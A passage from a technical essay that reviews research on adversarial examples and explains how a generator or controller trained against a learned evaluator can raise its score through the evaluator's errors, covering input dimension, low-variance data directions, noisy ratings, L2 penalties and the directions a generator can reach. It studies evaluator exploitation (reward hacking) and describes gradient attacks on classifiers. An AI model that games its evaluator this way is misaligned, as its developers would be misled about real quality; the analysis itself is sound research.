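The largest study of this kind is *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). The researchers shrank three sets of large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side:

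- **VegSeed** has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- **Food-30** has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- **ResynthDB** has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

The researchers used four types of network. Three are convolutional networks (MobileNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet), which they trained first on ImageNet and then on the new pictures. The fourth feeds the output of CLIP, OpenAI's image encoder, into a small classifier, and only the classifier learns from the new pictures. They trained each type with no defence, with JPEG compression of the input, with a denoising step, and with adversarial training. Repeating this at four resolutions on three datasets produced 192 networks.

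The attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped as soon as the network misclassified the picture. The researchers recorded the mean squared change in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. For each network, they reported the mean squared change that was enough to make it misclassify 90 percent of the pictures it had first classified correctly.

As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most resistant network at each resolution fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. For Food-30, this means the typical change in each pixel value fell from 1.8 percent of the pixel range to 0.75 percent.

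The √d rule predicts a larger fall. Under the rule, the change per number that an attacker needs is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its square is proportional to $1/d$. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side multiplies $d$ by 39, so the squared change should fall by a factor of 39.

The type of network that was hardest to fool varied, so these figures partly compare different networks. The next table follows each type separately on two of the datasets. Each entry is the factor by which the mean squared change needed to fool the network fell between 64 and 400 pixels, calculated from the results of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

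| Network | Food-30, no defence | Food-30, adversarial training | ResynthDB, no defence | ResynthDB, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 28 | 14 | 92 | 342 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 6 | 132 | 235 |
| EfficientNet | 14 | 13 | 8 | 23 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 7 | 5 | 26 | 26 |
| *Prediction of the √d rule* | *39* | *39* | *39* | *39* |

The necessary change fell in every case, by factors of 5 to 342, so the √d rule predicts the direction correctly but the size poorly. One reason could be that the rule describes only how much an attacker gains from a given change. The gain an attacker needs depends on how far the right answer leads the others, and that lead may grow when a classifier sees more detail. This would explain a fall of less than 39-fold. The very large factors all come from ResynthDB, where the classifier has to detect faint traces of the generator. Malekzadeh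 Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension matters more when a task depends on such weak cues.

The CLIP results can't be used as evidence about dimension. These networks resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it, and the paper doesn't specify whether the attack changed the pictures before or after this step. If it changed them afterwards, the attacks on all the CLIP networks had the same 150,528 dimensions, and the fall must have another cause, such as the extra detail in the larger pictures. If it changed them before, the dimension did vary, but the resizing limited how the changes could reach the encoder. Excluding the CLIP networks changes the fall for ResynthDB from more than 20-fold to about 48-fold, because the hardest network to fool at 400 pixels was a CLIP network with JPEG compression.

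Most of these attacks only had to produce some wrong answer, whereas training on an evaluator has to push the score in one particular direction. The closest equivalent for a classifier is a targeted attack, which has to produce a wrong answer chosen in advance. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried targeted attacks on the networks that were hardest to fool. Averaged over the target classes, the mean squared change needed was about two to four times as large as for an untargeted attack. This change also fell as resolution increased, by about 26-fold on VegSeed, 8-fold on Food-30 and 19-fold on ResynthDB.

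### Concentration of measure

The √d rule attributes vulnerability to the network's gradients, but another explanation attributes it to the geometry of high-dimensional space. If that explanation is right, even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples.

Pictures made of $n$ independent random numbers between 0 and 1 can be divided into two classes by whether their average is above 0.5. When $n$ is large, the average is almost always close to 0.5, so nearly every picture is close to the border between the classes. The distance to the border has a standard deviation of about 0.29 whatever $n$ is, while the longest distance between two pictures is $\sqrt{n}$. For a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, the longest distance is 111, but more than 99.9 percent of the random pictures are within 1 of the border. Changing every number by 0.009 moves a picture that far.

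Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, and it does not depend on where the border runs. For any set that fills at least half of the space of possible pictures, the share of the space farther than $\varepsilon$ from the set is at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$, which is about 4 percent for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.0003 percent for $\varepsilon = 2$.

Shafahi and colleagues used this to prove a theorem about any classifier that assigns no more than half of the space to a given class. Let $U$ be the highest density of the class, compared with pictures spread evenly over the whole space. In the corrected form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, a random picture from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example with a mean squared change of at most $\gamma$, with a probability of at least

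$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

If $U$ stays bounded as $n$ grows, this probability approaches 1 for any fixed $\gamma$. But neighbouring pixels in real pictures resemble each other, so a class fills only a tiny part of the space and $U$ is very large. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged digits by copying pixels, $U$ grew just fast enough to cancel the effect of the larger $n$.

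To measure how much space real classes fill, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues computed the volume of a box containing all of each class's pictures, with its sides along the main directions in which the pictures vary. They wrote this volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, so a larger $\lambda$ means a smaller share of the space. The average $\lambda$ for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96, and it also rose for the other two datasets. The classes therefore shrink at least exponentially as the dimension grows, which violates the assumption that $U$ stays bounded.

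With classes this small, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The density $U$ is at least $e^{\lambda n}$, so in high dimensions the formula gives a positive probability only if $\pi\gamma$ is larger than about $\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.80$, this requires a mean squared change of about 0.25, equivalent to changing every number by half its range. The actual attacks typically needed a mean squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001.

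The estimates of $\lambda$ are rough. To calculate a volume in up to 27,648 dimensions, the researchers needed at least 30,000 pictures per class, and they made most of these by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. These copies probably fill less space than new photographs would. But 0.25 and 0.0001 are so far apart that the guarantee would still fail if the estimates were moderately wrong.

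The failure of this theorem does not prove that a safe classifier exists. That would also require the classes to be far enough apart, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real pictures. They leave open whether the trend in their results comes from geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

The data affect vulnerability even when the dimension is fixed. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 numbers) with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 numbers). The photographs were far easier to turn into adversarial examples, whether or not the network had adversarial training. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained the same type of network on three tasks, each with 11 classes and pictures of the same size. The network was easiest to fool when it had to recognise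 photo-editing styles, where two pictures from the same class often differ more than two from different classes. It was hardest to fool when the classes were separate bands of brightness. Evaluators with different tasks can therefore differ in vulnerability for reasons unrelated to dimension.

### Separate training at each resolution

Showing the same scenes at every resolution removes only some of these differences. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained each network at a single resolution, so a 400-pixel network has different weights from a 64-pixel one as well as different input. The 400-pixel network can learn from fine textures that are missing from the smaller pictures, and attackers may find these textures easier to imitate or erase. Its filters also cover a smaller part of the scene, a difference that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues avoided by spreading the filters out. Higher-resolution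 networks were also usually more accurate on unaltered pictures.

Adversarial training may have been weaker per pixel for larger pictures. The researchers used up to 200 attack steps with a step size of 0.01 at every resolution. If that is the Euclidean length of a step, as is usual for this kind of attack, the training attacks could move a picture a Euclidean distance of at most 2. The mean squared change per pixel at that distance is 39 times smaller in a 400 by 400 picture than in a 64 by 64 one. This difference could explain some of the fall in the adversarially trained networks, but not in the undefended ones.

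Resizing can also affect how well a network learns. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs to a range of sizes and trained a network at each. The networks were generally easier to fool when the pictures were larger, but most attacks also worked better when the pictures were very small. They suspect that networks overfit on tiny pictures, since accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell at those sizes.

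Testing one network at several resolutions avoids the differences between separately trained networks. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, did this with classifiers adversarially trained at 224 pixels per side. They kept the limit on the change to each pixel fixed, so the √d rule predicts more damage in larger pictures. But all the classifiers were most accurate under attack at 256 or 288 pixels. The best one classified 57.3 percent of the attacked pictures correctly at 256 pixels, compared with 56.1 percent at 224. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose by a similar amount, which apparently outweighed the effect of the stronger attack.

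With twice the limit per pixel, the same classifier got 30.4 percent right at 224 pixels, 31.0 percent at 256 and 27.9 percent at 320, so at 320 the stronger attack outweighed the gain in accuracy. The range of sizes is narrow, since a picture of 320 pixels per side has only about twice as many numbers as one of 224. All the classifiers had also been adversarially trained, which weakened the dependence on dimension in the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. Evaluators with ordinary training may therefore not show the same improvement.

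## When a higher score is not a better output

Training can raise the score further when the output has more numbers, and whether this exploits the evaluator or improves the output depends on where the evaluator's errors lie. If the error is spread thinly across all the numbers in the output, high dimension leads to exploitation under sign steps but hardly matters under plain gradient steps. If the errors lie in directions along which the training data hardly vary, both kinds of step can exploit the evaluator even when the output has only two numbers.

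### True gain and spurious gain

Suppose that the true objective and the evaluator are both linear, with weights $w^*$ and $w$. The evaluator's weights are then the true weights plus an error $u$, and a change $\delta$ to the output raises the score by

$$w\cdot\delta = w^*\cdot\delta + u\cdot\delta.$$

The true gain, $w^*\cdot\delta$, is real improvement, and the spurious gain, $u\cdot\delta$, is exploitation when it is positive. Training follows $w$, which contains the error, so it usually produces some of both.

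Suppose the true objective depends on only ten of the output's $d$ numbers, with equal weights of 0.32, so that $w^*$ has a Euclidean length of 1. The error consists of small random weights on all $d$ numbers and has a length of 0.1. If the numbers in ordinary outputs are independent and have variance 1, the true objective also has variance 1, and the error adds only 0.01 to the variance of the score. The correlation between the score and the true objective is then $1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or 0.995, for every $d$. A developer who compared the scores with people's judgements of ordinary outputs would find almost perfect agreement.

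A sign step of size $\varepsilon$ gains $10 \times 0.32\,\varepsilon = 3.2\,\varepsilon$ from the ten numbers that matter. Each of the other numbers has a typical error weight of $0.08/\sqrt{d}$, and the step moves all of them in the direction that raises the score. For large $d$, they add a total spurious gain of about $0.08\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which exceeds the true gain above roughly 1,600 dimensions.

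| Numbers in the output | True gain, sign step | Spurious gain, sign step | Spurious share, sign step | Spurious share, plain gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3.2ε | 0.1ε | 4% | about 1% |
| 1,600 | 3.2ε | 3.2ε | 50% | about 1% |
| 16,384 | 3.2ε | 10ε | 76% | about 1% |
| 786,432 | 3.2ε | 71ε | 96% | about 1% |

A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gains about $\eta\|w^*\|_2^2 = \eta$ from the truth and $\eta\|u\|_2^2 = 0.01\,\eta$ from the error, so about 99 percent of its gain is true at every $d$. The step barely moves the many numbers with tiny error weights. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) similarly reports that, for fitted linear models, limiting the largest coordinate change can lead to fundamentally different results from limiting the Euclidean length of the change.

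The plain step's advantage lasts only while the output can still improve. Suppose no number can move more than 1.7 standard deviations from its average. The ten useful numbers reach their limits after a true gain of about 5.5, and any further gain comes from the error. Gaining another 5.5 from the error takes about a hundred times as many plain steps as the first 5.5 did. When the output is a full picture, the spurious gain could eventually pass 100, so a very long run with plain steps would end with much the same result as a run with sign steps.

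### Errors where the data hardly vary

In the illustration, every number varied equally in the training data. Real data vary much less in some directions than in others, and errors in the low-variance directions are hard to detect. If the data have standard deviation $s$ along a direction, an error weight of $a$ in that direction changes the scores of ordinary outputs by only about $as$ and adds $a^2s^2$ to the evaluator's mean squared error. When $s$ is small, $a$ can therefore be large and still add almost nothing to the training error.

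In this example, the ten true weights stay the same, but the whole error is in one extra number and is just large enough to add 0.01 to the mean squared error, as before. The output now has only 11 numbers, and its correlation with the truth is 0.995 in every row of this table.

| Standard deviation of the extra number in the data | Error weight | Spurious share, sign step | Spurious share, plain gradient step |
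|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 24% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 76% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 97% | 99.99% |

With a large error weight, the plain step does worse than the sign step because it moves the extra number the most. The correlation does not show this. When the data vary equally in all directions, a correlation of 0.995 means the evaluator's weights and the true weights are about 6 degrees apart. In the last row of the table, the correlation is the same but the weights are 89 degrees apart.

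A low-variance direction can also be a combination of numbers that vary a lot individually. Suppose sharpness and colour saturation nearly always rise and fall together in a set of rated pictures, and people care only about sharpness. The difference between the two then hardly varies, so an evaluator with a weight of 0.2 on sharpness and 0.8 on saturation gives these pictures almost the same scores as the true weights, 1 and 0. If a generator can change the two separately, a plain gradient step raises sharpness by $0.2\,\eta$ and saturation by $0.8\,\eta$. The score rises by $0.68\,\eta$ but the true objective by only $0.2\,\eta$, so about 70 percent of the gain is exploitation.

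### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, used low-variance directions to argue against the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. They argued that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the input dimension $d$ grows, the classifier's ordinary score and the change an attacker can make to it both grow in proportion to $d$, so their ratio stays constant. This is right for a smoothly enlarged picture, where neighbouring pixels move the score in the same direction. If the input values are independent, their contributions to the ordinary score partly cancel, and the ratio still grows like $\sqrt{d}$.

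To test the argument, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side by interpolation, added a little noise, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) at each size. An SVM finds the boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin. Both classifiers got 2.7 percent of the digits wrong. Fooling them on 99 percent of the digits took a change of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Per pixel, the changes were 0.16 and 0.155, nearly the same even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

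This seems to contradict Shafahi and colleagues' finding that neural networks became easier to fool on enlarged digits. The penalty on large weights in these SVMs may explain the difference, since it encourages a classifier to average neighbouring pixels. Tanay and Griffin note that a weaker penalty would have given lower error rates.

They also constructed a problem with 10,000 dimensions and no adversarial examples. In every picture the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Following its gradient from a picture in the black class turns the right half grey and then white, so the picture really changes class. Training against an evaluator like this would have thousands of numbers to change, and nearly all the gain in score would reflect a real improvement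 in the output.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) reduces its alternative explanation to two dimensions. Each picture depends on two numbers, and the training pictures lie along a line, with one class at each end. Many straight boundaries separate the classes perfectly. One that crosses the line at a right angle is as far as possible from both classes, and a picture has to change into the other class to cross it. A boundary tilted until it is almost parallel to the line classifies all the training pictures the same way, but it passes very close to them, so a tiny change away from the line is enough to cross it.

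The same thing happens when the data vary slightly in the second direction. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tanay and Griffin calculated that tilting the boundary from 10 percent to 90 percent of a right angle changes only 0.2 percent of the answers. If the correct answer depends only on the high-variance direction, this tilt increases the share of a plain gradient step's gain that is spurious from about 2 percent to 98 percent.

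Petersen and Zech give a condition for when such a change produces an error. Let $D$ be the distance from an input to the classifier's boundary, $D^*$ its distance to the true boundary, and $\varphi$ the angle between the learned and true weights. For linear classifiers, a step just across the learned boundary by the shortest route changes the classifier's answer but not the true one if

$$D^* > D\cos\varphi.$$

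If the learned weights match the true ones, the two distances are equal and $\cos\varphi = 1$, so the condition fails and the true answer changes too. A large angle makes the condition easy to meet. In one of the paper's examples, all the data lie on a single line, and the classifier answers every example correctly even though its weights point almost perpendicular to that line. As the angle approaches a right angle, the adversarial examples can get arbitrarily close to the data in any space with at least two dimensions.

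These examples show that an evaluator can be exploited even when the output has few dimensions. Dimension could still matter, because a larger output may have more low-variance directions in which the evaluator can be wrong.

### Noisy ratings and penalties on large weights

A classifier's boundary can tilt without much changing how it classifies the training data, and Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting causes the tilt. If one training picture has a wrong label, the classifier can often fit that label by tilting the boundary towards a direction in which the picture differs slightly from the others. L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, discourages this.

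Tanay and Griffin tested this by training SVMs to distinguish 3s from 7s at seven penalty strengths. They measured the tilt as the angle between the learned weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. It rose from about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty to about 83 degrees with the weakest. With weak penalties, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, and the weights moved into directions in which the digits vary little. The weights never moved into directions in which the digits don't vary at all, because a classifier can't use such a direction to fit a mislabelled digit.

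The example of sharpness and saturation shows why the penalty helps. Among the weight vectors that fit the rated pictures, the penalty selects the shortest, (0.5, 0.5). These weights are still wrong, but a plain gradient step now raises sharpness and saturation equally, as in the data, so the whole increase in score reflects a real improvement. Exploitation is still possible if the generator can change saturation more easily than sharpness.

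With noisy ratings, choosing the shortest weights that fit the data exactly does not guarantee robustness to small changes in the input. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) studied linear models trained on noisy labels, where small input changes barely affect the true objective. The data have many low-variance directions, and the model fits every label exactly, noise included. As the number of examples grows, the model's error on ordinary new data goes to zero, but its error goes to infinity if someone may change each input by a fixed Euclidean distance, however small.

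Both can happen because the fitted noise ends up in many low-variance directions. On ordinary data its effects are small and largely cancel, but an adversary can make them add up. Hao and Zhang note that the model stays robust when the labels have no noise. They extend the result to very wide two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. People often disagree about which of two pictures is better, so an evaluator that fits every rating exactly also fits noise.

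Their results for L2 regularisation are mixed. When the variances and the true weights fall off slowly from one direction to the next, no strength of the penalty gives both a fast fall in ordinary error and robustness to small changes. When either falls off quickly, a model that uses only the few directions with the most variance can have both, but it is hard to know how many directions to keep.

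The penalty also depends on the units. Developers often rescale inputs so that every number, or every direction, has the same variance in the training data. Penalizing all the rescaled weights equally allows huge weights on low-variance directions in the original units. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel of the digits this way, the SVM's test error fell to 1.2 percent, but changing pixels near the edge of the picture, outside the digit, could now change the answer. When they rescaled every direction, the test error was 1.5 percent, and a change of about $10^{-18}$ was enough to fool the SVM.

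The evidence is weaker for neural networks. Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits, once with a weak penalty and once with a penalty a thousand times stronger. The stronger penalty lowered the test error from 1.6 to 1.2 percent. Attackers also had to make larger changes to the images to fool the network, and those changes made more sense to people. But in their experience, the penalty helps less as networks become more nonlinear. Li and colleagues also varied the penalty in small digit classifiers and found no consistent effect on accuracy under attack. The only clear difference was in the networks' confidence in their answers.

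### More numbers, more uncovered directions

The main reply to Tanay and Griffin is that larger outputs usually have more directions in which the data hardly vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that 98 directions account for 90 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each. Haldar and colleagues' estimates of intrinsic dimension for pictures of dogs and churches suggest that nearly all the numbers added at higher resolutions created more opportunities for error.

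Haldar and colleagues distinguish changes that keep an input within the set of possible data from changes that take it outside. Changes of the first kind tend to be visible and can mislead a person too, because they move a picture towards another class. When such a change alters an evaluator's score, much of the difference is likely to reflect a real change in quality. Changes of the second kind can mislead the network while a person still gives the right answer. In simulations with 100 directions of real variation, the share of an unrestricted attack that stayed within the possible data fell as the researchers added dimensions. When they instead fixed the total at 2,000 dimensions and increased the number of directions with real variation, the networks became harder to fool.

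In directions with no variation at all, the error comes from leftover starting weights, as with the copied pixels. Melamed and colleagues proved a lower limit on its size for two-layer networks that learn only their first layer of weights. If $\ell$ of $d$ directions are perpendicular to the data, and $k$ of the network's $m$ neurons are active, the gradient in those directions probably has a length of at least

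$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{d}}.$$

With half the neurons active and almost all directions uncovered, this is about 0.5 at any output size. Such an error behaves like the evenly spread one in the first illustration, but is about five times as long. Its spurious gain grows with dimension under sign steps but not under plain steps. If there are enough uncovered directions relative to the network's width, the same small change can also fool the network on many different inputs, as in the random networks of Bubeck and colleagues. Smaller initial weights or a large enough L2 penalty reduces the problem.

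Errors from noisy ratings can make plain steps depend on dimension too. In ordinary linear regression with $n$ examples and label noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the error weight along a direction with standard deviation $s$ is typically about $\sigma/(s\sqrt{n})$, if $n$ is much larger than the number of directions. With 10,000 ratings, noise of 1 and a direction with standard deviation 0.01, the typical error weight is 1, as large as the whole true objective in the illustrations. One such direction accounts for about half of a plain step's gain but adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. A thousand such directions account for 99.9 percent of the gain and add about 0.1.

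With more of these directions, the output also has to move less along each one. If there is only one, training must move the output by 1 along it, or 100 times the usual standard deviation, to raise the score by 1 through errors alone. With a thousand directions, the output has to move only about 0.001 along each, a tenth of the usual standard deviation. Checking each direction separately would easily catch the large move but not the thousand small ones. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* gives conditions under which the error under attack grows without limit as developers add features, while the ordinary test error goes to zero. But it also finds that extra features can make a model more robust, so the effect depends on what the added features contain.

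### A narrow band of actions

Controllers have few output numbers, but the data recorded from them may cover only a small part of the possible actions. Suppose a developer trains a critic for Hopper on records from a single controller, which always gives the thigh and the leg nearly the same torque. Plotted against each other, the two torques form a thin band along the diagonal, as in Tanay and Griffin's two-dimensional case. The data include almost no actions in which the torques differ much, so the critic's scores for those actions may be badly wrong.

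A controller can exploit such an error by moving far in one direction. With one torque at 1 and the other at −1, the action is about 1.4 from the diagonal. If the critic has an error weight of 1 in that direction, the predicted return can rise by 1.4 with no real improvement. Having only three torques therefore doesn't protect Hopper from this kind of exploitation, although the controller has to choose actions far outside the band to gain this much.

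Luck also plays a larger part in whether a small output has a serious error in an uncovered direction. Melamed and colleagues' bound on the leftover gradient holds with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, where $\ell$ is the number of uncovered directions. The guaranteed probability is only 6 percent with one uncovered direction and 53 percent with 12, as in a Humanoid controller whose 17 torques vary in only five directions. With thousands of uncovered directions, the bound is almost certain to hold.

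Small outputs are also much easier to cover with data. If the difference between Hopper's thigh and leg torques has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the data, adding random noise of 0.1 to every torque while collecting records raises it about tenfold or more. With the same number of records, the typical error weight then falls by about the same factor. Adding noise to pictures also gives every direction some variance, but a linear evaluator of full pictures has 786,432 weights, and people would have to rate at least that many noisy pictures to determine them all. Haldar and colleagues see a similar problem in adversarial training, which needs many more examples to fill in the missing directions around the data.

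## The dimensions a trained generator or controller can move

An evaluator may be wrong in thousands of directions, but training can exploit only the errors that the generator can move its output towards. Unlike an attacker who edits pixels freely, a generator changes its pictures only through its weights, so it may be unable to produce some patterns. This restriction can remove most of the effect of output dimension. But it protects less than a count of directions suggests, because the generator can exploit the evaluator through just a few directions if the evaluator is sensitive to them.

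### From weights to outputs

Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights (the Jacobian), with one row for each number in the output and one column for each weight. If $g$ is the reward gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to the weights is $J^\top g$. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta J^\top g$. For a small step, the output then changes by

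$$\Delta x \approx J(\eta J^\top g) = \eta\, J J^\top g,$$

and the score rises by

$$g \cdot \Delta x \approx \eta\, g^\top J J^\top g = \eta\,\|J^\top g\|_2^2.$$

A plain step on the pixels themselves would gain $\eta\|g\|_2^2$, so the difference lies in the matrix $JJ^\top$. We can describe this matrix by a set of perpendicular output directions $u_i$, each with a strength $\sigma_i$, which is how far the output moves along $u_i$ for the most effective weight change of length 1. The gain is then

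$$\eta \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(u_i \cdot g)^2.$$

Each term is the generator's strength in one direction times the evaluator's sensitivity in that direction. If the strength is zero, the term is zero, however wrong the evaluator is in that direction. The reachable dimension is the number of directions with non-zero strength, and it cannot exceed the number of trainable weights.

A generator that makes pictures of 512 by 512 pixels might be able to alter only their overall colour, by adding one number to all the red values, one to the green and one to the blue. Its reachable dimension is then 3, although the evaluator receives 786,432 numbers. If the evaluator is the linear one from the worked example, with random weights, the best colour shift of 0.01 raises the score by about 0.014 standard deviations, the same as for a Hopper action. A sign step of 0.01 on the pixels raises it by 7.1 standard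 deviations. The colour shift gains so little because the 262,144 random weights within each colour mostly cancel.

The colour generator would not need more steps to exploit the evaluator than direct changes to the pixels would. A plain step on the three colour weights gains about $\eta$ on average, as much as a plain step on all the pixels, because each colour weight moves 262,144 pixel values at once. For the same gain, however, the colour generator changes each value about 500 times as much, so its exploitation would be easier to see.

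All of this assumes that the evaluator's weights are random. If the evaluator instead gave every red value a positive weight of typical size, it would score redder pictures higher, and raising every red value by 0.01 would alone gain about 3 standard deviations.

### Attacks on part of the input

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how the number of available directions affects attacks on trained classifiers. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and larger residual networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they chose a random subset of its pixel values and let the attack change only those, in 16 gradient steps. They varied the size of the subset and the maximum size of the change, and recorded how often the classifier was wrong. They got similar results on MNIST with random directions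 that each involve all the pixels.

The attacks still worked when most of the numbers were off limits. Success fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about 10 percent of them, which for ImageNet means about 15,000 of 150,528. The results for different subset sizes also fell on nearly the same curve when the researchers plotted success against

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

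Here $\dim X$ is the number of values in the picture, $\dim V$ is the number of directions the attacker can use, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the size of the change. That size is measured in the $p$-norm, with $p = \infty$ and $q = 1$ for the max norm, and $p = q = 2$ for the Euclidean norm. An attacker who loses three quarters of the directions therefore needs four times the limit under the max norm, but only twice the limit under the Euclidean norm.

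The exponent follows from the dual-norm rule. In a linear model, the largest gain is $\varepsilon$ times $(\sum |g_i|^q)^{1/q}$, where the sum runs over the numbers the attacker can change. A random tenth of the numbers contributes about a tenth of the sum, and taking the $q$-th root produces the exponent $1/q$. The rule works less well for $p = 1$, which limits the total size of the changes. The best attack on a linear model then puts the entire change on the single most sensitive number. The formula predicts that subset size makes no difference, but this prediction failed for small subsets.

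These experiments avoid a weakness of the comparisons across resolutions, which used a separately trained network for each picture size. Godfrey and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and varied only the directions open to the attacker. Their results are therefore evidence about reachable dimension but not output dimension, since each classifier always received a whole picture of the same size.

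For generators, the Euclidean version is usually the better guide. An attacker who controls three pixel values changes only those three, while the colour generator changes the whole picture with three weights. Suppose a generator can move in $k$ random directions, each spread over all $d$ numbers. A change of size $\varepsilon$ per number has length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the gradient has length 1, the part of it within reach has length of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so the gain is

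$$\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\cdot\sqrt{k/d} = \varepsilon\sqrt{k}.$$

The √d rule still holds, but d is the reachable dimension instead of the output dimension. Godfrey and colleagues similarly conclude that an attack confined to a subspace is effectively equivalent to an unrestricted attack on an input with as many dimensions as the subspace.

Results for random directions may understate the danger because, as Godfrey and colleagues point out, an attacker could do better by choosing the subspace. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes efficient attacks of this kind, including some that search only coarse patterns and others that use a separate network to choose the subspace. The directions a generator can reach are not random either, because they are learned from real pictures.

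### What narrows or widens the reach

If training leaves Stable Diffusion's decoder unchanged, the picture can move in at most 16,384 directions from any starting point, one for each number in the latent. That is about 2 percent of the directions available when every pixel can change freely, so by the $\sqrt{k}$ rule the gain is about seven times smaller. The actual gain may shrink by less than this, because the decoder's directions correspond to ways in which real pictures differ, and a useful evaluator has to be sensitive to many of those.

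A generator can change its output much more along some reachable directions than along others. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured this for generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator that turns a short list of latent numbers into a picture in one pass. They used a network that approximates people's judgements of similarity to calculate how strongly the picture changes along each latent direction. The table gives the number of directions that account for nearly all of the total squared strength.

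| Generator | Latent numbers | Directions for 99% | Directions for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC6 | 4,096 | 297 | 661 |
| BigGAN | 256 | 10 | 149 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 325 |
| StyleGAN2, faces (512 pixels per side) | 512 | 7 | 41 |

Wang and Ponce also searched for pictures that strongly activate single units of AlexNet, an image classifier. With the FC6 generator, limiting the search to 500 of the 4,096 directions did not lower the highest activation they found. A generator can therefore have far fewer useful directions than latent values.

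The weak directions could still matter for exploitation. Wang and Ponce showed people changes along the weakest and strongest directions. Only 48.5 percent reported seeing any change along the weakest, compared with 93.5 percent along the strongest, even though the steps along the strongest were 5 to 10 times smaller. If a change that people cannot see raises an evaluator's score, the rise is almost certainly error.

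In a diffusion model, the number of dimensions that can move also depends on the stage of noise removal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, examined how the model's prediction of the finished picture responds to changes in the noisy one. At middle noise levels, the prediction could move in fewer than 10 percent of the possible directions in every model they tested, but close to the finished picture it could move in nearly all of them. Training that adjusts only the last step of noise removal might therefore be able to change the picture in more directions, although Chen and colleagues varied the noisy picture and not the weights.

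Many developers, including Clark and colleagues, train a low-rank update instead of all the weights. This does not necessarily make the reachable dimension small. For a layer with 320 inputs and 320 outputs, a rank-4 update freezes the 102,400 original weights and adds the product of a 320 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 320 matrix, which together have 2,560 trainable weights. The update can change the layer's output in only four directions, but the picture can change in far more because training chooses the four directions, the layer processes many parts of the picture, and later layers transform the result. A hundred such layers would have 256,000 trainable weights, many more than the 16,384 numbers in the latent.

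Sharing weights across prompts is a different kind of restriction, because each training step follows the average of $J^\top g$ over a batch of pictures. Suppose that for each picture this vector is the sum of a common part $h$ and an independent random part with average squared length $s^2$. Over $N$ pictures, the average has an expected squared length of

$$\|h\|_2^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}.$$

Errors specific to one picture therefore tend to cancel in large batches, while flaws that affect every picture remain. This favours shared changes, such as a texture or a colour scheme, over patterns fitted to a single picture. Clark and colleagues found that a generator trained on just 45 prompts, each naming an animal, also applied its learned style to other subjects.

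### Optimising pixels and optimising latents

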